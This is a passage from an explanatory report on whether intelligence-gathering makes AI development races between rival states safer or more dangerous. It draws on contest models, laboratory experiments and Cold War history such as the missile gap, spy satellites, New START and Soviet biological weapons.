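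In Emery-Xu and colleagues' main example, µ is 1.44 and enmity is 0.9. Public information is safer than private information when m is below 6 and more dangerous above that. The extra danger does not keep growing as m rises. With the same values, the 2013 formulas, where m is infinite, give a risk of about 0.49 for both public and private information.

As luck becomes more important, the danger falls faster when capabilities are public than when they are private. With public capabilities, most of the danger comes from evenly matched states that skimp on precautions to gain a tiny edge. That edge loses much of its value as soon as luck plays a part, so both states quickly restore their precautions. Most of the danger with private capabilities comes from weak states that hope their rival is weak too. They never learn that they are too far behind to compete, so a little more luck changes their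 behaviour less.

Emery-Xu and colleagues expect a race to be less decisive early on, when nobody knows which approach will work, and more decisive near the end. If they are right, spying calms rivals most when the finish is far off and could alarm them most when it is close, which is also when governments will most want intelligence. They also expect a race to be highly decisive when the technology is a new version of an existing one. An AI race would fit that description if projects mainly added computing power to familiar methods rather than depending on an undiscovered idea.

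Decisiveness is hard to measure, and a value of 6 does not correspond to anything an analyst could look up. The model also assumes that both states know and agree on how decisive the race is. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that a state might cut corners just because it thinks its rival believes the race is decisive. A spy who reported only on the rival's technology would miss what the rival believes.

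Their historical examples are suggestive at best. In the space race, the United States turned out to be close behind and sped up its programme after Sputnik, which fits the claim that a small gap leads to racing once both sides know about it. But Dafoe attributes the change in American policy to public alarm rather than new intelligence. The other example of a small gap is South Africa, which built six nuclear weapons in secret without setting off a race. South Africa had no close rival for the same goal, so its case is weak evidence of what two evenly matched competitors would do. Emery-Xu and colleagues also open their article with the wartime fear of a German bomb, where better information might have removed a reason to hurry.

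They also relaxed the 2013 model's assumption that only the winner's project can cause a disaster. Risk then goes up whatever the two sides know, partly because each state suffers less of the harm caused by its own carelessness. A leading state that learns its rival is far behind also has less reason to feel safe, since the rival's system could still do harm.

The model does not include spying. States start with a given amount of information, and Emery-Xu and colleagues leave to later research how states might get it, whether by disclosure or espionage. In a plain-language summary of the work, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager warn against relying heavily on any one model, including their own, but they tentatively conclude that it is better for rivals to know each other's capabilities early in a race.

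### Do laggards give up when they learn they are behind?

One hope for better information is that a project will stop racing if it learns it is far behind. Research on prize contests supports this, although people who run contests usually want trailing contestants to keep competing.

*Designing Dynamic Contests* (Bimpikis, Ehsani and Mostagir, 2019) studies two competitors who have to complete two stages to win a prize, and who don't know at the start whether the first stage is even possible. News that a rival has finished the first stage discourages the competitor who is behind, because the rival will probably win, but it also encourages that competitor by showing that the goal is achievable.

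The size of the prize determines whether the laggard stays in the race. A competitor that has finished the first stage will carry on if the prize covers the cost of the second. The laggard needs a larger prize because it has two stages left and may lose the race in either. If the two stages take equally long on average and the competitors do not mind waiting for their money, the laggard needs a prize at least three times as large as the minimum that would keep the leader going. A laggard that hears nothing about its rival's progress may continue because it does not know that it is behind.

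Governments that expect the winner of an AI race to dominate the world may keep racing long after an ordinary company would stop. A spy's report of a rival's breakthrough could also remove their last doubts that the technology is possible.

Reports that a rival has made no progress have the opposite effect. When each competitor can see the other's failures as well as its own, both lose faith in the project sooner. If two governments could see each other's AI projects stall, they might both conclude that the goal was further away than they had thought. Contest organisers want to avoid this, and Bimpikis and colleagues found that organisers can often do better by keeping progress secret for a while and then announcing it. Ely, Georgiadis and Rayo (2026) similarly concluded in *Prizes and Feedback in Dynamic Contests* that an organiser who wants as much effort as possible should hide successes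 early in the contest and reveal them later.

A laboratory experiment supports the discouraging effect. In *Information Provision in Dynamic Contests*, Mostagir, Chen and Yeckehzaare had pairs of people compete to solve two puzzles, each of which involved choosing items of different weights and values to fit into a knapsack. In some contests the first puzzle was certain to have a solution, and in others there was a 20 or 40 per cent chance that it had none. Some players heard at once when their opponent solved the first puzzle, some heard only after a set time, and others heard nothing unless the opponent won the whole contest.

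When players knew that the first puzzle had a solution, those who learned they were behind tended to quit, while those who heard nothing kept playing. When the puzzle might have had no solution, many more of the players who heard nothing quit, presumably because they suspected they were wasting their time. Mostagir and colleagues found no sign that an opponent's success encouraged anyone. This evidence is unusually direct because the experiment changed what the players knew and kept the task the same. But the players were competing for small sums, could leave for another paid option and had no way to cause a disaster.

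Theories also disagree about how competitors behave when they are far apart. Bimpikis and colleagues describe an older model by Harris and Vickers in which effort increases as the gap closes. Hörner's model, which Dafoe cited, predicts the opposite, because a firm far ahead wants to make its lead permanent and one far behind wants to avoid being left behind for good. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe a model by Stafford and colleagues in which a larger gap makes a race safer if the rivals are on reasonable terms and more dangerous if they are bitter enemies. A report that a rival is a long way off will therefore not always calm a government that is desperate not to lose.

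### Learning how careful a rival is

The models of Armstrong and of Emery-Xu and their colleagues vary what teams know about each other's capability. A spy might also discover whether the rival is taking precautions, which can matter as much. The 2018 blog post gives a rule for two players who can each move resources from safety to speed. A player should do so only if the proportional loss in its own safety, divided by the proportional gain in its chance of winning, is less than the share of value it would lose if the rival won instead.

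A government gains less by winning the race if its rival is careful. Suppose it values a safe AI of its own at 1 and a rival's safe AI at 0.8. Its own project has a 60 per cent chance of being safe, and it learns that the rival's has a 90 per cent chance. The rival's victory is then worth 0.72 to the government and its own only 0.60, so it has no reason to cut corners to win. If it instead learns that the rival's project has a 30 per cent chance of being safe, the rival's victory is worth only 0.24, and the government has a strong reason to hurry.

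News of a rival's caution is less useful between enemies. A government that values a rival's success half as much as its own would be content to lose only if the rival's project were at least twice as safe as its own. At an enmity of 1, the government thinks the rival's success is as bad as a disaster, so the rival's caution makes no difference.

People also responded to their rival's caution in an experiment reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026). The 338 participants raced in pairs. In each round, a player chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. Each Unsafe choice increased the player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round after that had a 20 per cent chance of being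 the last.

Fernández Domingos and Han had planned to test whether a higher maximum risk would make people more careful, and whether people who disliked risk would play more safely. The results supported neither idea. When they looked for other patterns, they found that players were more likely to choose Unsafe after their opponent had just done so. In their fullest analyses, an opponent's Unsafe move raised the odds of an Unsafe reply by roughly 80 to 90 per cent. Players who were behind tended to take more risks than players who were ahead, but this result was weaker and depended on which other factors the analysis included.

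This suggests that seeing a rival take or skip precautions can lead a competitor to do the same. But every player could see the opponent's moves, so the game did not test the effect of transparency, and the pattern emerged only after the planned tests had failed. The game also gave players little reason to value shared restraint, since a setback hurt only the player who suffered it. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a closely related game for language models in which each player earns 2 points in a round if both choose Unsafe and 1 point if both choose Safe. In an AI race that could end in disaster for everyone, each side would have more reason to welcome the other's caution.

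### Seeing a rival stop

Information does more good in models where rivals can keep reacting to each other. An early example is *Information leakage forces cooperation* (Matsui, 1989), which models two players in a repeated game. Before the game begins, there is a small chance that espionage will reveal one player's entire plan to the other, who can then revise its own. Matsui showed that this possibility can rule out outcomes that are worse for both players than an available alternative.

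The argument is roughly as follows. Suppose two players each plan to cheat the other forever. One could change its plan to cooperate permanently if the other opens with a particular unusual move, and to cheat otherwise. If nobody spies, the change leaves it no worse off. If the other player steals the plan, it will see the offer and make the move, and both will be better off. The possibility of spying therefore makes mutual cheating unstable.

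Those assumptions fit an AI race badly. The players expect to keep meeting indefinitely, whereas an AI race might end with one side in permanent control. The spy is also assumed to obtain a complete, genuine plan that the rival will follow, but real projects often change their plans, and their leaders may not have decided what they would do in a crisis.

Two models from 2026 come closer to the case of AI companies that would like to slow down together. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) considers two firms that keep advancing a technology until they stop for good. Each firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. As the firms advance the technology, the risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits grows, and it disappears once both have stopped.

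If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the race eventually ends. Neither firm will go past the point where one more step would add proportionally less to its profits than to the risk of disaster, even if its rival stood still. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will notice and stop too, because the rival has nothing more to gain. Competition can still take the technology further than a single firm would.

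Delay can undo this, because if news of a stop travels too slowly, a firm that stops alone may leave its rival racing for a long time, so neither wants to stop first. There are then equilibria in which both firms race forever and disaster is certain. With faster news, every equilibrium ends in a stop, although the firms may go past the limit because each would like the other to stop first. Under further conditions, this overshoot is at most proportional to the average delay. A spy's prompt report that a rival has stopped may therefore be more useful than a detailed but late report on its technology.

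The effect of monitoring also depends on trust. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each firm may suspect that its rival is a fanatic who will never stop. When suspicion is strong, both race until disaster strikes. When it is moderate, they may either stop immediately or race to disaster, and a moderate improvement in monitoring can make things worse. A firm that will quickly learn of its rival's decision can wait and see instead of stopping unconditionally, and if both wait, neither stops. Stopping becomes a stable choice again only when monitoring is faster still, so perfect intelligence would help.

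In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) changed the rules so that firms can slow down, pause and restart. Safety research advances at a steady speed, and disaster becomes possible only when the leading firm's technology gets ahead of it. The firms can race, or they can advance their technology only as fast as safety research. The threat that a rival will speed up again gives each firm a reason to keep to the slower pace.

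This works less well if firms can hide what they have built. In one version of the model, a firm's new capabilities stay secret for a fixed time before it deploys them. A firm that breaks the slower pace can use this time to build a lead before its rival responds, and a longer delay makes doing so more tempting. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that transparency about internal capabilities is important. They do not discuss espionage, but spying on a rival's undeployed systems would shorten the delay in the same way, provided the rival knew or suspected it was being watched. The model leaves out the risk that monitoring will also reveal weaknesses to an enemy, which is central to Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman's work on arms control.

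Even perfect observation cannot make firms hold back if they would both rather race. The simplest version of the model assumes that the danger is constant once technology gets ahead of safety. Suppose that racing together would raise both firms' profits by 10 per cent a year and pacing together by 5 per cent. The firms then prefer to pace only if racing brings a yearly disaster rate of at least 5 per cent. That is a very high risk for everyone else, but the firms count only their own lost profits. If they also cared about the harm to other people, they would slow down at a lower level of risk. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China, where much would depend on how large each government believed the danger to be.

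## What did intelligence-gathering do in the nuclear arms race?

Intelligence-gathering gave the United States and the Soviet Union a much clearer view of each other during the Cold War. This ended some false fears and made treaties possible, but both countries went on building missiles in large numbers. In the late 1940s, the United States knew so little about the Soviet Union that its best maps of some regions dated from tsarist times. By the early 1970s, it could count Soviet missile launchers from space.

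### The missile gap

In 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket that can carry a nuclear warhead to another continent, and used the same type of rocket to launch Sputnik. American analysts then tried to forecast how many ICBMs would follow. The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970), which contains an internal review from 1968, traces how far they went wrong:

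| Date of estimate | Soviet ICBM force |
|---|---|
| December 1957 | Up to 500 missiles between mid-1960 and mid-1961 |
| February 1960 | 140 to 200 launchers by mid-1961 |
| September 1961 | 10 to 25 launchers in service |

Even the last figure was too high. Historians on the JFK Library panel *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy* put the true number in 1961 at four.

The forecasts frightened Americans because the United States expected to have only a few dozen ICBMs by 1961 and relied mainly on bombers. A surprise attack might have destroyed the bombers on the ground and left the country unable to retaliate.

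American analysts knew a good deal about the missile itself, because they could monitor Soviet test flights and work out its range and the likely weight of its warhead. But they had almost no evidence about how many missiles the Soviet Union was making or where it was putting them. In a briefing note he dictated in February 1961, the CIA's chief estimator, Sherman Kent, admitted that analysts would have preferred to give no numbers. They gave numbers anyway because the threat was so serious and military planners needed something to work with.

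They filled the gap with assumptions about what the Soviet Union wanted. Because it could build ICBMs quickly and had much to gain from doing so, they assumed that it would. When they found no missile bases, they reasoned that they might have looked in the wrong places. They later concluded that Soviet leaders had decided in about 1958 to deploy only a few of the first ICBMs, which were cumbersome, and to concentrate on a better model.

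The same thing had happened a few years earlier with bombers. At an air show in 1955, the Soviet air force flew the same aircraft past foreign observers several times to make its fleet look larger. American analysts came to expect 500 Soviet bombers by 1961. The CIA then showed that Soviet factories could not be producing nearly that many. The expected threat moved from bombers to missiles, but the journalist Fred Kaplan pointed out on the panel that the figure stayed at 500.

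The U-2, a spy plane that flew too high for Soviet fighters to reach, had helped end the bomber scare. The US Air Force had credited the Soviet Union with about 100 modern M-4 bombers, but U-2 photographs of the main Soviet bomber bases showed none, according to Muszyński-Sulima (2023), in *Cold War in Space*. The plane was less useful in addressing the missile scare. President Eisenhower disliked violating Soviet airspace and allowed hardly any flights in 1958 and 1959, and the country was too big for a few flights to rule out hidden bases. On 1 May 1960 a Soviet missile shot down a U-2, and Eisenhower approved no more flights.

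Satellites took over in August 1960, when the secret Corona programme, after a dozen failures, put a camera into orbit and used an aircraft to catch the capsule of film it sent back. Thirteen months after this flight, analysts cut their estimate of Soviet ICBMs to between 10 and 25 in *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), an intelligence estimate that the State Department has since published in part. Muszyński-Sulima wrongly dates the cut to one month after the flight. By the time of the 1961 estimate, analysts thought they had good coverage of just over half the areas where Soviet ICBMs were most likely to be. In April 1960, before any satellite had returned a picture, a group of American intelligence officers had already concluded that the Soviet Union had only one working ICBM site, but the official forecast did not change.

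The Air Force rejected the new figure too. Its intelligence chief thought that the Soviet Union already had about 50 launchers and would have about 250 by mid-1963, while the official forecast for that date was 75 to 125. High estimates served the Air Force's interests because a larger Soviet force helped justify buying more American missiles and bombers.

Eisenhower also could not show people the evidence that reassured him. The U-2 flights were illegal, and they were kept secret even from Congress, while Air Force officers leaked the most alarming estimates to journalists. In early 1960 Allen Dulles, the head of the CIA, refused to tell senators what was in the latest estimate. Senator Stuart Symington instead asked him to divide 36 by 12. When Dulles answered, the *New York Times* reported that he had conceded a three-to-one Soviet advantage in ICBMs. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the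 missile gap that year and won the presidency.

### Why the United States still built a thousand missiles

Two days after the September 1961 estimate, the *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Kennedy* set out Robert McNamara's plans for the following years. It is the best evidence on whether good news about a rival leads a government to build fewer weapons.

McNamara proposed raising the number of American ICBMs and submarine-launched missiles from 122 in 1961 to 1,887 in 1967. The Air Force and Navy wanted 3,569. He turned them down partly because he trusted American intelligence. If the Soviet Union built many more missiles than expected, he wrote, the United States would find out in time to expand its own programme. New Minuteman missiles, the main American ICBM, would take about 26 months to order and install, and he was increasing production capacity as insurance.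 His decision is a practical example of the calming argument, that a government can delay building weapons if it expects to detect a rival's buildup in time.

But McNamara refused mainly for reasons other than intelligence. He had calculated that the extra missiles would destroy very few extra targets, so they were not worth their cost of about $10 billion. He also thought that a US attempt to build enough missiles to disarm the Soviet Union in a first strike would probably fail and might provoke an arms race. Both arguments would have held even if the Soviet force had been considerably larger, so satellite intelligence explains at most part of the restraint.

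The plan was restrained only by comparison with what the services wanted. It would multiply the American missile force by more than fifteen, just after analysts had discovered that the Soviet Union had hardly any ICBMs. Kennedy asked why the country needed so many missiles if the other side had fewer than expected. Tim Naftali, a historian on the JFK Library panel, said the answer was political, because nobody wanted to be responsible if the Soviet Union began a big programme the next day and was ahead four years later. In December 1962, McNamara told Kennedy that his approach was to take what the country reasonably needed, "double it and buy it", in a conversation reproduced in Arms Control Wonk's *Action, Reaction* (2014).

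By 1967 the United States had 1,000 Minuteman launchers and 656 launchers on submarines, exactly as McNamara had planned six years earlier. In his "Mutual Deterrence" speech that September, he defended planning for the worst plausible case. He believed that the Soviet Union was not seriously trying to gain the ability to disarm the United States, but he called the question in a sense irrelevant because the United States would keep enough weapons to retaliate whatever Soviet intentions were. He also said that the country would not have needed such a large arsenal if it had known more about the forces the Soviets were planning.

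That remark strongly supports the calming argument, since it comes from someone who had made the decisions. But it concerns planned forces, which satellites cannot photograph. John Prados, another historian on the panel, compared the problem to predicting how many carriages a city railway's managers will decide to buy in ten years, when an observer can count only those running today. In 1961 McNamara noted that Soviet leaders might not yet have decided how many missiles to build, and that American decisions would influence them. If they had not decided, even a spy at the top of the Soviet government could not have reported the number.

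Muszyński-Sulima argues that reconnaissance satellites stabilised the whole rivalry. Part of the evidence is that American defence spending fell as a share of the economy once the Corona satellites were working. This is weak support, because the share can fall as the economy grows even if spending doesn't, and the missile force was expanding rapidly in the same years.

The claim that satellites made an American first strike less likely is stronger. In the early 1950s senior officers such as Curtis LeMay, who commanded the American bomber force, had wanted the government to consider attacking before the Soviet Union became too strong. That idea depended on fear of a growing Soviet advantage, which Corona showed did not exist. But the United States was also putting its missiles into submarines and underground silos, where a surprise attack was much less likely to destroy them. This would have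 made Americans feel safer even without photographs, so it is hard to say how much of the change the satellites caused.

### Telling Khrushchev that his bluff had failed

The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had encouraged the missile scare because he knew that his country was behind and feared that the United States would exploit its weakness. William Whalen, an American army officer working for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had access to the intelligence estimates and was passing secrets to the Soviet Union. Prados thinks this let Khrushchev see what American analysts believed while he was trying to mislead them. Soviet intelligence-gathering could therefore have helped to prolong the false American fear of a Soviet lead in missiles.

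In October 1961 the Kennedy administration decided to expose Khrushchev's bluff. The deputy defence secretary, Roswell Gilpatric, told an audience of businessmen in Virginia that the United States had tens of thousands of nuclear delivery vehicles. Reeves explains in *Missile Gaps and Other Broken Promises* that the speech was really meant for Khrushchev.

The speech reassured Americans and alarmed Khrushchev. According to Naftali, Soviet records show that once Khrushchev knew Washington had seen through him, he decided he had to frighten the United States in other ways and put pressure on it around the world, rather than retreat. Naftali believes this led to the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when the Soviet Union secretly sent nuclear missiles to Cuba. Khrushchev also wanted to protect Cuba from an American invasion, so the speech was probably not the only cause. Naftali finds it odd that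 nobody in the administration suggested telling Khrushchev privately, since the Kennedy brothers had a secret channel to him.

Satellites were more helpful once the crisis had begun. Clouds spoiled Corona's attempt to photograph Cuba, but its pictures of Eastern Europe showed no preparations for a major war. Kennedy could then judge that the Soviet Union was not about to attack there.

### How spying from space became legal

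Eisenhower had tried to get permission for this kind of surveillance. At the 1955 Geneva summit he proposed Open Skies, under which the United States and the Soviet Union would exchange plans of their military installations and let each other's aircraft photograph them. Khrushchev refused. Muszyński-Sulima suggests that he had little to gain from mutual openness, because Soviet spies could already get inside the American government while American spies could hardly operate in the Soviet Union.

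The Soviet Union then unintentionally solved part of Eisenhower's problem by launching Sputnik. The satellite flew over the United States without American permission, which made it harder for the Soviet government to object when American satellites flew over Soviet territory. The Soviet government objected anyway until 1963, and never explained why it stopped.

The Soviet Union probably accepted American spy satellites because it was getting its own and found them just as useful, according to *Technology and politics*, a chapter from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). American silence may have made acceptance easier. From 1961 American officials refused to discuss their spy satellites in public, and Jimmy Carter, in 1978, was the first president to officially admit that they photographed the Soviet Union. Lyndon Johnson had let the secret slip in 1967, when he told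 an audience that space photography had been worth ten times the cost of the whole space programme because it showed how many missiles the enemy had.

The two governments wrote this tacit acceptance into law in the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972), which restricted defences against missiles. Article XII let each side use its own "national technical means of verification" to check compliance, in keeping with international law, and banned interfering with those means or deliberately concealing activity from them. The Interim Agreement of the same year, which froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles, contained the same terms. Neither agreement defined "national technical means" or mentioned satellites. American officials did not want to list their secret systems, and the Soviet Union did not want to endorse American listening posts in neighbouring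 countries.

The agreements made each side's view of the other's weapons dependable, though they added little to what it could already see. In 1971 satellites could watch undisturbed, but either side could still have chosen to hide its silos or blind the other's cameras. After 1972 doing so would have broken a treaty, and would itself have been a warning.

The negotiators also chose limits that satellites could check. Satellites could easily count missile silos and large radars, but not the warheads inside a missile. The Interim Agreement froze the number of launchers without limiting warheads, and both countries then fitted several warheads to each missile. Monitoring had helped to stop the competition in launchers, but the competition in warheads continued.

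Intercepting a rival's signals proved harder to protect than photography, because radio signals are easy to scramble and missile silos are difficult to hide from a camera. During test flights, missiles radio back measurements of their own performance, called telemetry, which American listening posts picked up. SIPRI reports that in the mid-1970s Soviet spies discovered how much the American systems could collect, and the Soviet Union began to encrypt the signals. A later agreement, SALT II, tried to ban only encryption that interfered with verification, but the United States never ratified it, and the two sides argued about which encryption was allowed. Much of what matters in an AI project is also data that its owner can encrypt.

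### What remains after New START

From the 1980s onwards, arms treaties added information that spying could not provide. New START, which came into force in 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads each. The two countries told each other where their weapons were and sent inspectors to check. According to the Congressional Research Service, in the treaty's first eleven months they exchanged more than 1,700 notifications, and the United States carried out 16 inspections in Russia and Russia carried out 17 in the United States.

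Inspections under New START stopped during the Covid pandemic, and Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023. *After New START* (2026) notes that American officials still reported that Russia was within the limits. In September 2025 Vladimir Putin offered to keep to the limits for another year if the United States did the same, but without verification. Donald Trump said it sounded like a good idea, but the two governments reached no formal agreement, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

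Each country now relies mainly on satellites and other national technical means to judge the other's nuclear forces. Both have also lost the treaty's protection against interference with those systems. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* predicts that their intelligence services will feel this loss more strongly over the coming years. In Meduza's *The last nuclear guardrail falls this week* (2026), the nuclear policy expert Pavel Podvig argues that the treaty's system of inspections, data exchange and notifications was worth more than its limits.

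The years from 2023 to 2026 offer modest evidence that intelligence can support restraint without inspections. American analysts could still form a judgement, and neither country rushed to add warheads. But the analysts had more than a decade of inspections and declarations to build on. That knowledge will go out of date, and two countries starting an AI agreement would have nothing similar.

### A treaty that nobody could check

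Biological weapons show what can happen when a treaty has no verification and satellites are of little help. The Biological Weapons Convention, which countries began signing in 1972, bans developing, making and stockpiling such weapons but provides for no inspections. The United States had given up its own programme in 1969. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then expanded its programme, partly through Biopreparat, a network of ostensibly civilian research institutes that eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

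Satellites could photograph the buildings, but a plant that grows bacteria for vaccines looks much like one that grows them for weapons. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The American government suspected a weapons accident. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some respected Western scientists found this plausible. The West got firm evidence of the scale of the Soviet weapons programme only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted to the programme in 1992.

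Pasechnik, a well-placed defector, revealed what years of outside observation could not. But governments cannot plan on defections, and he came forward by choice, about fifteen years after the expansion began.

American deception may have made matters worse. Around 1970, American agencies were using double agents to feed Soviet military intelligence false information about chemical weapons research, hoping to waste Soviet effort. Raymond Garthoff, a historian and former American diplomat, reported in 2000 that the FBI had also spread the false story that the United States was secretly continuing its biological programme. If Soviet leaders believed this, they had reason to think that the convention was a fraud and that they needed their own weapons.

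Historians have not shown that the false reports caused the expansion. The Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons since the 1920s, and ambitious scientists were urging its leaders to invest in genetic engineering. Soviet officials were also cheating, so they may have assumed that the Americans were too. The story still matters for the argument that intelligence-gathering calms rivals, because rivals who expect to be spied on can plant frightening lies as well as reassuring ones.

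Some Soviet scientists believed that the American biological weapons programme still existed. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, visited American sites with a Soviet delegation in December 1991 and found abandoned or converted buildings. He later wrote that the trip persuaded him that the Americans had stopped. A similar visit in the 1970s might have removed one of the justifications for the Soviet programme, although its supporters had others.

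### The German bomb

The nuclear race began with a mistaken fear about a research programme. Many scientists joined the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build an atomic bomb, because they thought Nazi Germany might get one first. Germany had excellent physicists and had started early. But in 1942, German officials decided a bomb was unlikely to be ready in time to affect the war, and kept the work small.

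Allied intelligence found that Germany was taking heavy water, a substance useful in some nuclear reactors, from a plant in occupied Norway. This alarmed the Allies rather than reassuring them, and they sent saboteurs to the plant in February 1943 and bombers that November. The reports about heavy water were accurate, but the German programme was nowhere near a weapon.

By early 1944 British intelligence had concluded that Germany had no large bomb programme. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, did not think the evidence was good enough to rely on. He believed that without positive proof to the contrary, he had to assume Germany's best scientists were working on a bomb with their government's full support. Analysts of Soviet missiles reasoned in much the same way fifteen years later.

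In November 1944, an American mission following the Allied armies in search of German nuclear research found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was far from having a bomb. Samuel Goudsmit, the mission's chief scientist, told an American officer that the United States would now not need to use its own bomb. The officer replied that if the United States had such a weapon, it would use it.

The Manhattan Project did not slow down after the United States learned that Germany had given up on building a bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat, who had joined because of the German threat, left at the end of 1944 when he heard the news. He was the only scientist to leave for that reason. By then the United States had spent most of the money and was still at war with Japan, which American officials had discussed as a target as early as 1943. Soviet spies inside the project were also helping to prepare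 a new rival.

The same news might have had more effect in 1942, before the American government had committed to a huge industrial effort. This is impossible to know, but the episode suggests that reassurance has to come early. Once a project has money, staff and momentum, the people in charge can find new reasons to finish it after the original one has disappeared.

### The war scare of 1983

Spies may have helped to calm both sides of the Cold War in the early 1980s, when Soviet leaders feared that the United States might launch a surprise nuclear attack. In 1981 they ordered their intelligence services to look for signs that it was preparing one, in an operation called RYaN. Officers in London, for example, had to watch how many lights were on in government buildings at night.

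Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer there who was secretly working for Britain, later said that few of the officers expected an attack, but they reported warning signs because Moscow had asked for them. Their superiors could then treat these reports as evidence that the danger was real.

In November 1983 NATO held Able Archer, an exercise in which its officers practised the procedures for using nuclear weapons. Some Soviet forces went on alert, including aircraft in East Germany that could carry nuclear bombs. Leonard Perroots, an American general responsible for air force intelligence in Europe, noticed unusual activity and advised against raising the American alert level. A 1990 American government review concluded that this decision was lucky, because Perroots did not know how worried the Soviet side might be. More complete information could have led a different officer to take precautions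 that made Soviet leaders more nervous.

Rainer Rupp, an East German spy at NATO headquarters in Brussels, was meanwhile sending secret documents to East Berlin. He later said that his reports had assured the Soviet side that NATO was not preparing to attack. If so, he did almost exactly what Ardenia's agent did in the earlier example. However, much of the evidence for his influence comes from Rupp himself and his former colleagues, and it is unclear what effect his reports had on Soviet leaders.

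Historians also disagree about whether Rupp had a serious danger to prevent. American analysts concluded in 1984 that Soviet leaders had not really expected an attack, but according to the 1990 review, their fear might well have been genuine. Among later historians, Nate Jones takes the danger seriously, while Simon Miles argues that Soviet leaders knew Able Archer was an exercise and that RYaN was still far from fully working.

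Gordievsky's effect on the West is better documented. The British government passed his information to Washington, and President Reagan was surprised to learn that Soviet leaders might really fear the United States. In January 1984 Reagan gave a more conciliatory speech. His advisers had been preparing a softer approach for months, so Gordievsky probably strengthened a change already under way.

His reports were unusual because they described the other side's fears. Satellites could show the West how many missiles the Soviet Union had, but not that its leaders thought an attack might be imminent. A government that learns of such fears can stop doing the things that cause them, which is useful even if its rival learns nothing in return.

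### Do spy satellites prevent wars?

Single episodes leave room for argument about causes. In *Spying from Space* (2021), Bryan Early and Erik Gartzke looked for a general pattern in data from 1950 to 2010. For pairs of countries, they recorded whether either had reconnaissance satellites and whether the two became involved in a military dispute with many casualties.

Such disputes were significantly less likely when either the potential attacker or target had satellites, and the effect was especially strong when both did. According to the researchers' summary for the Lowy Institute, an Australian research organisation, the result held after accounting for each country's power, the distance between the two, their alliances and any existing rivalry.

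They explain the result mainly by the loss of surprise. An army preparing to invade has to gather troops, vehicles and supplies, which satellites can see. Knowing this, the attacker may decide that the attack is no longer worth trying. The target also has less reason to strike first, because it expects some warning. Unlike secret agents, satellites can deter an attack in this way because they keep working even when everyone knows about them.

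This is a weaker explanation of why disputes are also rarer when the potential attacker has the satellites. Early and Gartzke suggest that when one side has an obvious military advantage, the other usually makes concessions instead of fighting. Some of the peace in their data may therefore come from weaker countries giving way.

The comparison is imperfect because countries that can build and launch satellites tend to be rich and technically advanced, and others might hesitate to attack them even without satellites. Statistical controls reduce this problem but don't remove it.

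The larger problem for the calming argument is that the study is about attacks. A planned invasion loses much of its value once the target sees it coming, but a laboratory that makes a breakthrough still has it even if a rival knew it was close. Research also has no equivalent of massing troops at a border.

The United States and the Soviet Union watched each other from space from the early 1960s and never fought a major war with each other. But over the same period the Soviet ICBM force grew from four missiles to roughly 1,600 launchers, the level at which the Interim Agreement froze it in 1972.

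## What can outsiders learn about an AI project?

American analysts could count Soviet missile launchers because silos are large, distinctive and stationary. AI projects have fewer such targets. Early writers worried that AI had no equivalent of the uranium a bomb programme needs. Specialised chips and the electricity to run them now partly fill that role, but an analyst who finds the chips must still work out what their owner is doing with them.

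How much outsiders can learn depends on the question. They can usually tell whether a large project exists, and often roughly how big it is. Judging how capable its AI systems are is harder, and its safety practices and its leaders' intentions leave hardly any physical trace. The main sources of information compare roughly like this:

| Source of information | Finding a project | Measuring its size | Judging its capability | Judging its safety practice and intent |
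|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and power use | Good for large sites | Good | Poor | Very poor |
| Chip supply | Fair | Good for countries, fair for single projects | Poor | Very poor |
| Hiring and finance | Fair | Fair | Poor | Poor |
| Publications and released models | Good for open projects | Poor | Good, but only as a minimum | Fair |
| Intercepts | Fair | Fair | Good | Fair |
| Agents, leakers and former staff | Good, but unpredictable | Fair | Good | Best available |

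### How would anyone know that advanced AI was close?

In *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (2020), Levin and Maas asked how anyone could tell when a crash programme could produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that at least matches people in every kind of thinking. They called this stage the runway, when researchers have made the main theoretical discoveries and the remaining problems are clear enough that a government could greatly speed up the work by spending more.

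Money achieves much less before researchers know how to divide up a problem. Levin and Maas suggest that the United States would probably not have had a bomb by 1935 even if it had spent 40 per cent of its GDP on military nuclear physics in 1932, because nobody yet knew what the parts of the problem were. By 1942 scientists could list them, such as separating isotopes and shaping explosives, and large teams could work on them at the same time. The Manhattan Project and the Apollo Moon programme each took about 0.4 per cent of American GDP at their peak, equivalent to about $80 billion a year in 2020.

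Levin and Maas expected governments' incentives to change abruptly once they believed they were on the runway. Before then, a government gains little by breaking an agreement on AI, but afterwards it may think that a few years of heavy spending would make it dominant. A spy looking for large building sites would notice the crash programme but could easily miss the discovery that prompted it.

Levin and Maas judged from outside signs that the field had probably not reached the runway by 2020. Almost no leading researchers claimed to have a complete plan for AGI. No AI laboratory had secured even a few billion dollars a year, although five technology companies each had research budgets above $10 billion. There were also no credible rumours of a secret American or Chinese project, and they thought such an open research community would have picked up any that existed.

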